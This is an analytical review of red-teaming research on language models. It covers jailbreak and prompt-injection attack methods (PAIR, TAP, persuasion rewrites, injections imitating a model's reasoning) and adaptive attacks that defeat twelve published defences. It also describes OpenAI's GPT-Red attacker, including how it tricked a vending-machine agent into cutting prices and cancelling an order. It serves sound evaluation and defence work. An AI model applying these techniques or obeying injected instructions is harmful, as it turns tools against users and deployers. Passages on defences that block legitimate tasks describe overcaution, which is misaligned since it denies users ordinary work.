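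These studies show that two attackers with similar general ability can differ greatly in their skill at attacking. They don't show how far a less capable model can overcome the capability gap, because parameter counts can't substitute for benchmark scores. A recent model with 9 billion parameters can match an older one many times its size.

Panfilov and colleagues remark that trained attackers transfer poorly to other targets, which would limit how much training helps after the target is updated. More recent results are better. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), an attacker trained on GPT-OSS-20B averaged 80% in in-domain tests and 72% out of domain. It did well against Qwen 2.5 7B but less well against Llama 3.1 8B. Training on a mixture of targets helped the attacker generalize. Some of what an attacker learns is still specific to its training target, so its success after an update may depend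 on how much the new version resembles the old one.

### Safety training and ability

The forecast also assumes that more capable targets are harder to attack. They often are, but two equally capable models can have very different safeguards because their developers put different amounts of work into safety.

Across the four attackers in Hagendorff and colleagues' study, Claude 4 Sonnet gave an answer with the highest harm score on 3% of requests, Llama 3.1 70B on 33%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and DeepSeek-V3 on 90%. Llama 3.1 70B is older and less capable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet it gave such answers to fewer than half as many requests. A formula that used only benchmark scores would wrongly predict that Llama is the more vulnerable of the two.

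*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a contest in which human attackers made 1.8 million attempts against AI agents running on 22 models. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but there were many exceptions. Attacks succeeded at quite different rates against the small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, although the two had similar abilities. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust.

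*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later contest with 13 models and compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but a correlation that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

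With only 13 models, this is weak evidence against the forecast as well. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which is consistent with a strong negative correlation or none. The contests also differ from the capability-gap study in that people wrote the attacks, the later contest consisted entirely of prompt injections, and participants could choose which models to attack.

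The relationship may be clearer within one developer's models. In the later contest, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. But a developer can improve safety training and general ability at the same time, so a steady decline within a family could be due to either or both.

Comparisons over time can mislead too if the attacker changes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* tested Claude Fable 5.1 some months after Fable 5, with a different attacker because the first was no longer the strongest available. The paper warns that any difference between the two results could reflect the new attacker as well as the new target. Running both attackers against both models would separate the effects of the two changes.

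Among open-weight models, *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also attributes differences in robustness more to safety training than to size, though it tested only four targets. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, refused all 50 harmful requests when asked directly but fully answered 72% of them after a simulated conversation that led up to the request. The effectiveness of its safety training depended on the type of attack, so even a single value of b for each target is a simplification.

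### Very weak and very strong targets

Under the formula, an attacker has its highest success rates against the weakest targets. But a very weak target may be unable to follow an attack, as with some small models in *JailMeter*. The same applies to agents. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B completed 10.2% of its ordinary tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 0.1% of the time.

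At the other end, targets approach the benchmark's maximum score. For a target that scores 90%, a gain of two percentage points lowers the predicted human success rate from 30% to 22%, so a few badly written exam questions could noticeably change the forecast. If most new targets score nearly the same, MMLU-Pro can't separate them, and someone would have to measure the gap with a harder test and refit the curve.

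Some later evidence agrees with the direction of the trend. *SoK* (2026) tested prompts written against one set of models on another set. On average, PAIR prompts succeeded more often against the new targets than against the models they were written for. The paper suggests this happens when the original model is more capable or has better safeguards. The first explanation would support the capability gap, but the second would make safety training the more important factor. The test also used stored prompts, so it is weak evidence about an attacker that can adapt to the new target.

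None of these 2026 studies repeats the full comparison of many attackers with many targets. They test parts of the argument, often with a different attack or measure of success. Repeating the original design with newer models would be the most direct test of whether k and b have changed.

### Tools and larger budgets

An attacker's success also depends on what it can do between prompts. Panfilov and colleagues found that changing the attack method shifts the curve relating attack success to the capability gap, even with the same models. A better method can therefore offset part of a widening gap without a more capable attacker.

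*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested how a larger query budget affects a frozen attacker, one whose weights don't change. The attacker either made independent attempts or revised its prompt after seeing each result from the target. More queries raised success in both conditions. Revision worked better than independent attempts for the same number of queries, and its advantage grew with the budget. A tester could therefore make up for some of a new target's improvement by giving the same attacker more queries.

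Tools can help in other ways. *Claudini* describes coding agents that discovered stronger attack algorithms by testing and improving existing ones. A better underlying model can also improve an attack system. Anvil's results, for example, depend on the model it uses.

Targets can use more computation too. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), forty people attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort without knowing which level they faced. The model was clearly least robust at the lowest level. This fits the forecast, because the attackers stayed the same while the target did more reasoning. But in the 2025 agent contest, turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference for o3-mini.

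Human attackers also make up for low success rates with many attempts. Participants in the contest analysed by Dziemian and colleagues succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, but they reached 13 of 37 goals. On every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that people were running out of ideas during the contest.

People can use language models too. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red-teamers on scenarios from the same contest when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could query the target. The forecast assumes that a person's ability is fixed, which would no longer be true of someone working with such a model.

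## Fixed and adaptive attacks compared on the same targets

Running a fixed attack set and an adaptive attacker against the same target is the simplest way to find out how much the fixed set misses. Researchers did this for image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, several years before anyone did it for chatbots. They concluded that a defence must be tested against an attacker who knows how it works.

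### The rule from image classifiers

An adversarial example is a picture altered so that a classifier gets it wrong but a person sees no difference. The usual way to make one is to follow the gradient, which measures how each small change to the picture would affect the classifier's error.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR machine-learning conference. Seven of them stalled standard attacks by making the gradient useless, but pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, and the researchers found them with other methods. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. One defence combined a new way of encoding pictures with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacks made for it. Its developers had reported 80% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues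 reduced that to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

They define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model, which states what the attacker may know and do. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker has to take the change into account. PAIR doesn't meet this definition on its own because, although it responds to each reply, nobody redesigns it for each new defence.

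By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences and defeated them all. Developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Even careful tests went wrong. In one, the developers' attack needlessly tried to fool detectors that did not affect the outcome, and a corrected attack lowered the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

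Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. Language models have weakened that conclusion, because an attacker model can read a description of a defence and plan an attack that gets past it. But a tester who runs PAIR unchanged against a new defence and calls the result adaptive is repeating a mistake from the evaluations criticised in 2020, because the attack has not been tailored to that defence.

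Some defences can pass adaptive tests. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the results reported for adversarial training. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, although it scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model to resist attacks, four filter text with a separate detector, and two run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Earlier evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, usually using fixed attacks or weak automated ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded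 more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Meta SecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but an adaptive search reached 96%. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning reached 98% against RPO, a protective prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a training method. They also beat StruQ, another training method, in every case tested. Data Sentinel, one of the hidden checks, missed almost no attacks according to its developers, but the trained attacker got past it every time.

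For the other seven defences, Nasr and colleagues ran a fixed attack and an adaptive one on the same models, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The fixed attack was one standard injection template. In the adaptive attack, an attacker model rewrote its earlier attempts after seeing the target's responses, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive |
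|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

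The fixed template scored zero on GPT-5 Mini in every row, so its results could not show whether any defence helped or whether the model needed one. Adaptive attacks succeeded at rates from 47% to 81% in the same rows.

Some of the gap arises because the search could send hundreds of queries, while the template was a single text. But the search rarely needed that many. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, the median successful search took 13 queries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200.

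Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defences add no robustness. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini the attack success rate was 75% without Spotlighting and 47% with it. The researchers ran only one search per scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs, so it would take repeated searches to tell whether Spotlighting helps on GPT-5 Mini.

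PIGuard did best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks that much legitimate work will incidentally stop some attacks too.

The twelve results don't mean that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which an agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because injections could not succeed in most of their scenarios. These designs suit only a limited range of tasks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter on the target's output let no secrets through in 15,000 adaptive attacks, while every defence that relied on the model's judgement eventually failed. The best of those lasted between 247 and 277 rounds, so they would have passed a test that ended after 200. The filter's task was fairly easy, since a leaked secret is much simpler to define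 than a harmful answer.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which compares the best fixed attack with the best adaptive one for each of several defences. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. Because the gap varies, a tester can't estimate the adaptive success rate by multiplying the fixed one by a standard factor.

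### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios, people and the automated search faced the same tasks, models and defences. The search succeeded in 69% of them with 800 queries per scenario. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, and the participants as a group needed fewer queries than the search to succeed.

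This comparison favours people because it compares one run of the search with everyone who tried a scenario, in some cases hundreds of contestants. Individual participants were much closer to the search. Only three attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Several independent runs would probably have narrowed the gap between the search and the group.

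The contest also shows that success per attempt can mislead when the attackers vary. With PromptGuard on, people succeeded in 23.8% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 9.3% on the same task without it. A detector that can only block messages is unlikely to have made the attack easier, so it is more likely that different people attempted the two versions, or that the same people had more practice or tried harder on one of them. Participants didn't know which versions had a defence.

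These were 2025 models, and results for GPT-5.5 on another contest's scenarios suggest that the relative performance of human and automated attackers has changed since then.

### Three Claude models

The twelve defences were mostly additions to a model. Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence compared fixed and adaptive attacks on three Claude models as Anthropic serves them. This is the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 that supplied the earlier figures on persuasion, and its latest version is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). It covers 7,826 goals in ten categories, from privacy to cybersecurity, and four families of attack:

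- TAP, the tree search that discards weak branches;
- PAIR, with up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel exchanges;
- PAP, the single persuasive rewrite without feedback;
- h4rm3l, which puts each request through six fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play templates.

During an attack, a scoring model flagged possible successes. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed each one, and Franco counted it as a jailbreak only if at least four rated the answer harmful. An earlier version of the study used three judges, one of which approved nearly everything it reviewed. The new panel is stricter and rejected 84% of the successes flagged for PAIR on Opus 4.8. Success rates are the percentage of attempts that succeeded, and a whole TAP or PAIR search counts as one attempt.

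| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| h4rm3l | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| TAP and PAP combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

h4rm3l's six fixed disguises almost always failed. TAP and PAIR together found 76% of the confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 92% of those on Fable 5, although h4rm3l made several times as many attempts. Each h4rm3l attempt was a single prompt, so it is fairer to compare success rates per goal. The disguises succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8. Some of those successes may have been on the same goal, so they covered at most 1.0% of the goals, compared with 8.5% for TAP.

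Fable 5.1, the newest of the three targets, was the least robust to the two attacks that all three faced. If more capable targets were harder to attack, one would expect the opposite. PAP, which uses one prompt and no feedback, came within about a percentage point of a full tree search.

On both Fable models, about half of TAP's successes came at the first step of the search, before the attacker had seen a reply. Together with PAP's results on Fable 5.1, this suggests that much of the advantage over fixed disguises comes from having a model write a new prompt for each goal. Feedback also helps, but how much is unclear because nobody ran TAP with the replies withheld. Franco attributes most of the remaining failures to attackers that rewrite their prompts after a refusal, which is a broader claim than these results support.

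### How firm the ranking is

Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models however many judges had to agree, but the order of the other two depends on that number. If one or two judges are enough, Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1. If all five must agree, Fable 5.1 has a rate of 4.11% and Opus 4.8 only 1.37%. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, classified just 20% of the flagged answers as harmful, while the others ranged from 58% to 67%, so four votes out of five often means every judge except Gemini.

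Fable 5 leads partly because it often returned nothing. It replied to 56% of attempts, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP's success rates are similar, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. PAP's still differ widely, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% in the same order. An empty reply protects the public, so the unadjusted rates are the better guide to how much harm gets through. The adjusted rates are more useful to a developer who wants to know what might happen after making a model less evasive.

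Franco argues that the change of attacker model before the tests on Fable 5.1 can't explain the whole result, since a better attacker should help every attack about equally, yet from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 PAP's rate rose about eighteenfold while TAP's less than doubled. This argument isn't very strong, because a better writer could easily help PAP more. PAP depends entirely on how well the attacker writes one prompt, while TAP's tree search can recover from a poor start. The drop in TAP's success on child-safety goals from 10.2% to 5.5% is stronger evidence, because a better attacker should not make a target look safer.

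A change in scoring also affects the comparison between PAP and TAP. In TAP's run against Fable 5.1, the attacker model also did the scoring during the search, which a different model had done before. The judges confirmed 94% of the successes it flagged, up from 60% for TAP on Fable 5. This may mean that the scorer is too cautious and misses real successes, which the judges never see. TAP's true rate on Fable 5.1 could therefore be higher than 8.75%, and the gap between PAP and TAP may be somewhat wider than the results show.

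Franco has not run the new attacker and scorer against Fable 5. Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

An adaptive attacker writes different prompts for each target, so the tester has to keep the procedure the same instead of the prompts. The procedure includes the attacker model and its instructions, the goals, the judge, the query budget and the attacker's access to the target. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a mismatch in procedure to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Both numbers may be correct, but we can't tell from them which drug is better.

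The three Claude models failed on different subjects. On cybersecurity goals, TAP and PAP together succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 1.17% against Fable 5.1 and 0.28% against Fable 5. On psychological manipulation, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 45.6%, the highest for any model on any subject. Someone who tested only cybersecurity would rank Fable 5.1 as much more resistant to attack than Opus 4.8, the reverse of the overall result. Comparing targets requires using the same goals for each, but the ranking still holds only for that mix of goals, which is a good reason to publish results by subject.

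The same judge should grade every target and every attack, though its error rate may still differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt can produce confused replies, which common judges tend to label as successes. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method.

Testing with a small query budget can understate how vulnerable a target is. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), attacks on Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust target tested, succeeded 13% of the time with a limit of 150 queries and 34% at the maximum budget. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li found a success rate between 0% and 1% when they counted only the attacker's first turn and kept the scenarios, attackers, targets and scoring fixed.

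An attacker may see only the target's final answers, or also its probabilities for each word, or its weights and internal workings. The attacker may or may not know which defence is in place. Nasr and colleagues measured how much that knowledge helps against the MELON defence on Llama 3.3 70B. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without it and 95% with it. Two studies of MELON could therefore differ by 19 percentage points just because only one showed the attacker the paper describing the defence.

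Targets must be attacked under equal conditions to be ranked, but not to show that a defence fails. To show failure, a tester should give the attacker every advantage the threat model allows, as Athalye and colleagues did. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, so they warn against using their attack success rates to rank the twelve defences. Equal conditions can also hide a weakness. Shah and colleagues trained their attackers equally, and some did worse than stored attacks.

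Rates from separate papers rarely meet these conditions and are hard to correct afterwards unless the researchers kept detailed records of every attempt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* describes comparison with earlier adaptive attacks as generally difficult because few come with code that others can run. Rerunning the older method on the current target is safer.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) tests four models under identical conditions and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Fable 5's result is compatible with the jailbreaks Franco found, since occasional harmful answers across ten categories are much easier to get than reliable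 help with a few very dangerous tasks. Estimating cost also makes it possible to compare attacks that use different mixtures of queries, computing and human labour, but the estimates need updating whenever the price of running an attacker model changes.

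## GPT-Red: an attacker trained alongside its targets

GPT-Red is an OpenAI language model that mainly writes prompt injections. It learned at the same time as its targets, whereas the trained attackers described so far practised on targets that did not learn from the attacks. Wallace and colleagues published an account of GPT-Red in July 2026, after OpenAI had used its attacks to help train GPT-5.6.

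### One round of training

OpenAI trains GPT-Red by combining self-play, in which a model practises against opponents that are also learning, with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of worked examples. OpenAI rewards GPT-Red for making a target fail within the rules, and rewards the targets, which it calls defenders, for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

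Each attack takes place in an environment that sets out the situation and the rules. Suppose the bakery's assistant can now read email and change prices. An environment for it might specify:

- the user's task, which is to summarise this week's emails from suppliers;
- the part the attacker controls, which is the body of one email;
- the attacker's goal, which is to get the assistant to set the price of a wedding cake to zero;
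- what the attacker can see, such as the user's latest message and the original email;
- any limits, such as a maximum length for the email;
- how to check whether the price changed and whether the summary is right.

GPT-Red writes a version of the email and tests it on the target with a software tool. The tool returns what the target did, feedback from judge models, and often the probabilities the target assigned to each piece of text. GPT-Red can then edit the email and try again, or write a short program that tests many variations, but only the version it finally submits counts.

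Programs and language models check that version against the rules, and the attacker gets no reward for an email that breaks them. If the email passes, the target receives it and continues its task. The training program then calculates the rewards and updates both models' weights.

The rules stop GPT-Red from winning in ways a real attacker could not. It can change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, so it cannot change, for example, the standing instructions a user has written for a coding agent. The target is also rewarded for finishing its task, because an assistant that refused to open any email would be safe from this attack but would fail to write the summary.

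Most of the prompt-injection environments come from tasks that OpenAI already used to train ordinary skills, such as searching the web, managing a calendar or writing code. The researchers interrupt the task and let the attacker edit something the target is about to read. In some environments, the attack has to be an image, such as a scanned document. Reusing training tasks makes it fairly easy to add attack scenarios as models learn to do new kinds of work.

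GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest safety training run any developer has published.

### Why the targets have to vary

In early runs with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that training against a varied set of targets, each robust to different attacks, pushed it to look for each target's particular weaknesses. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine frozen models and tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, so the attacker had been adapting to individual targets.

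They also ran smaller experiments to find out what self-play adds. Targets trained against a learning attacker improved faster, and ended up more robust on held-out tests, than targets trained against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could revise its prompts in response to the target's replies. When only the attacker learned, it did well against its own target but worse against others.

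### Earlier trained attackers

OpenAI was training attackers before GPT-Red. In 2024 its main concern was variety because, according to its research summary, automated attackers tended to repeat known strategies or invent new ones that didn't work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied a new method to both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Injections were harder because an outsider might want almost anything, even something as minor as a reply in the wrong language, and no single judge works for every goal. The researchers used language models to generate goals and judge whether attacks achieved them. GPT-Red's environments address the same problem by giving each goal its own test of success, and they cover a much wider range of tasks.

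*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns an agent that reads webpages and clicks and types in the user's browser. By December 2025, OpenAI was using an attacker it had trained by reinforcement learning to find the agent's weaknesses, so that the company could patch them before outsiders exploited them. GPT-Red practises on similar browser tasks, in which it may alter only part of a page, such as an advertisement or a comment.

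Earlier work had also used self-play. Wallace and colleagues cite *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, among the closest examples. In it, a single language model alternates between rewriting harmful requests as the attacker and answering them as the defender. Liu and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game and argue that an attacker and a defender trained in isolation overfit to each other's flaws. In OpenAI's smaller experiments, attackers trained against an unchanging target did worse against other models, which supports the argument for attackers.

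OpenAI's version is far larger, covers agents with software tools, and uses separate models for the attacker and defender. OpenAI can therefore release the defender and keep the attacker private, whereas a single model that plays both roles also learns to attack.

### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%.

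It is hard to tell how many human attempts the 13% figure covers, because OpenAI's announcement describes the figures as shares of scenarios, while the paper refers to average attack success rates. The number of attempts matters because people who keep trying succeed much more often than their success rate per attempt suggests, as they did against Claude Opus 4.5 in the original contest. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

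GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so comparing the two shows more about the effect of the training. Both tried to make a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini leak data in ten scenarios. They could choose which scenario to work on and use what they learned in one on the next. GPT-5.5 received instructions but no special training. It kept up with GPT-Red on the easier scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red succeeded on harder ones. Ten scenarios is a small sample, even with three runs for each attacker, but the result is further evidence that models with similar general ability can differ in their skill at attacking.

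In the most realistic test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, talking to customers, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then sent its attack to the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. Most outsiders would find this harder, because GPT-Red had a description of the system and a close copy of it to practise on.

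### Two ways to read a failure rate of 0.05%

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 are much better than those for earlier models. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that imitates the target's private reasoning, so that the target may treat an outsider's instruction as its own conclusion. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper's test of this class uses stored attacks from an attacker that specialised in them, so it is good evidence that OpenAI fixed a serious known weakness, but it does not show how well an attacker could adapt these attacks to GPT-5.6.

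GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are chat messages that try to override higher-priority instructions, such as those from an application's developer. Indirect injections, which arrive in outside material such as emails and webpages, worked more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives their average success rates per attempt as 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 32% chance of at least one success in ten attempts against Sol.

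The 0.05% could mean that GPT-5.6 resists direct injections in general, or that it has learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5, then used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-Red can still revise a prompt after seeing GPT-5.6's reply, but its weights were not updated against GPT-5.6.

In OpenAI's smaller self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate fell when the target learned to block a strategy, then rose again when the attacker found another. A tester who measured the target during one of those dips would have overestimated its robustness. The 0.05% might come from such a dip, or GPT-5.6 might have few weaknesses left for any attacker to find.

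### Testing attackers and targets from several dates

A tester can help separate these explanations by keeping old attackers and targets and testing every attacker against every target. Suppose a developer releases a new target in January, April and July. After each release, the tester trains the attacker further against the new target and saves a copy. The success rates in this table are invented, and the last two rows show two possible results for the July attacker.

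| Attacker | January target | April target | July target |
|---|---|---|---|
| January attacker | 40% | 15% | 1% |
| April attacker | 55% | 38% | 2% |
| July attacker, if the July target is robust in general | 60% | 50% | 4% |
| July attacker, if the older attackers have gone stale | 60% | 50% | 36% |

The January and April attackers almost always fail against the July target, but their results alone can't show whether the target is broadly robust or the attackers are out of date. The July attacker is a better test because it has practised against that target. If it succeeds only 4% of the time, the target is probably robust to more than the old attacks. If it succeeds 36% of the time, the July target is nearly as vulnerable to an up-to-date attacker as the January target was in January, and the low rates came from using old attackers.

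The older targets also show whether the July attacker is effective. If it succeeded only 5% of the time against the January target, its failure against the July target would be little evidence that the July target is robust. A 60% success rate against the January target rules out a generally weak attacker.

However, it does not rule out too little training against the July target, a problem that may also have affected some of Shah and colleagues' tests. Longer training would help to check this. So would adding human attackers or a separately built attacker, because a target that has learned to resist one series of attackers might still be vulnerable to a different kind. Every combination should also use the same goals, judge and query budget.

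Wallace and colleagues did make this kind of comparison, using saved versions of the attacker and the target from a single self-play run. Later attackers were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the target, so the attacker kept its old skills as it gained new ones. The experiment used a direct-injection task and a smaller target.

The main result for OpenAI's released models is closer to a single row of the table. GPT-Red attacked each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the contest scenarios, and its success rate fell with each release, to below 4% on GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had also used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train these models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The success rate could therefore have fallen partly because the models were adapting to one series of attackers. The most useful missing result is how well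 a successor to GPT-Red would do after training against GPT-5.6.

### Evidence that the robustness is general

OpenAI kept some material out of GPT-5.6's training to test whether its robustness carried over to that material. The researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out all tasks in which an agent writes software, and one dataset from each broad area, such as web search. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in these tests, and 89% in the best case.

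Attacks therefore still succeeded between 11% and almost 50% of the time, compared with 0.05% for direct injections. Some of the difference arises because the test attacks were chosen to be especially strong, and because grading errors can prevent even a perfect model from scoring 100%. The improvement is good evidence that training on weaker attacks helps against stronger ones and on unfamiliar tasks. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attackers, because GPT-Red also wrote the strong attacks in the test.

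Attacks written by people are better evidence of whether GPT-5.6 learned only to recognise GPT-Red's style. When the researchers replayed human attacks from the contest, one appeared to succeed, but a manual check showed that this was a grading mistake. GPT-5.6 had resisted them all, which makes it less likely that it learned only GPT-Red's style. But people had written those attacks for older models, and stored attacks often work less well on newer ones. A new contest in which people could try repeatedly against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

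A model can also look robust because it refuses too much. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its announcement and reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and did not refuse legitimate requests by default. This is plausible, since the training rewards targets for finishing their tasks. But neither the announcement nor the paper gives figures for over-refusal, so readers cannot judge how much the added robustness might have reduced useful work. The reduction can be large, as it was when Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with the PIGuard detector.

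Wallace and colleagues concede that GPT-Red was trained less on images, multi-message attacks and jailbreaks, so its low success rates against GPT-5.6 are mainly evidence about prompt injections in text. On the other hand, the contest-scenario tests leave out the extra protections OpenAI adds to its products, so real attackers should succeed less often than GPT-Red did.

### What outsiders cannot check

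OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally because it is too effective an attacker to release, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*. Keeping it private makes it harder for criminals to use, but also prevents independent researchers from repeating OpenAI's tests. TechRepublic notes that all the GPT-5.6 results come from OpenAI's own evaluations, and independent testing is needed to determine how well they apply elsewhere.

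Outside access to GPT-Red would be especially useful for comparing GPT-5.6 with other developers' models, which presumably never trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Suppose GPT-5.6 and a rival model were equally robust to several independent attackers, but GPT-Red broke the rival much more often. Familiarity with GPT-Red's attacks would then probably explain much of GPT-5.6's low failure rate against them. If GPT-Red also failed against the rival, familiarity would be a less likely explanation. OpenAI could let an outside evaluator run these tests on OpenAI's computers without handing over GPT-Red.

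Researchers can still attack GPT-5.6 with their own adaptive methods. This would test its robustness directly but would not show how GPT-Red compares in strength with publicly available attackers.

### Later results on GPT-6

OpenAI continued to update its attackers after July. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, OpenAI says it reran jailbreaks from earlier tests and then attacked the model with its latest internal attackers. This combination is sensible because old jailbreaks can reveal whether an earlier fault has returned, while the newer attackers can search for new ones. To complete the comparison, OpenAI would also need to publish how the latest attackers performed against older models.

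The next month, OpenAI published prompt-injection results for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Bao's (鲍) Chinese news report on the system card, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives the share of attacks each model resisted. The table converts those shares into failure rates and adds the GPT-5.6 figures.

| Model | Direct injections | Indirect injections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
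| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
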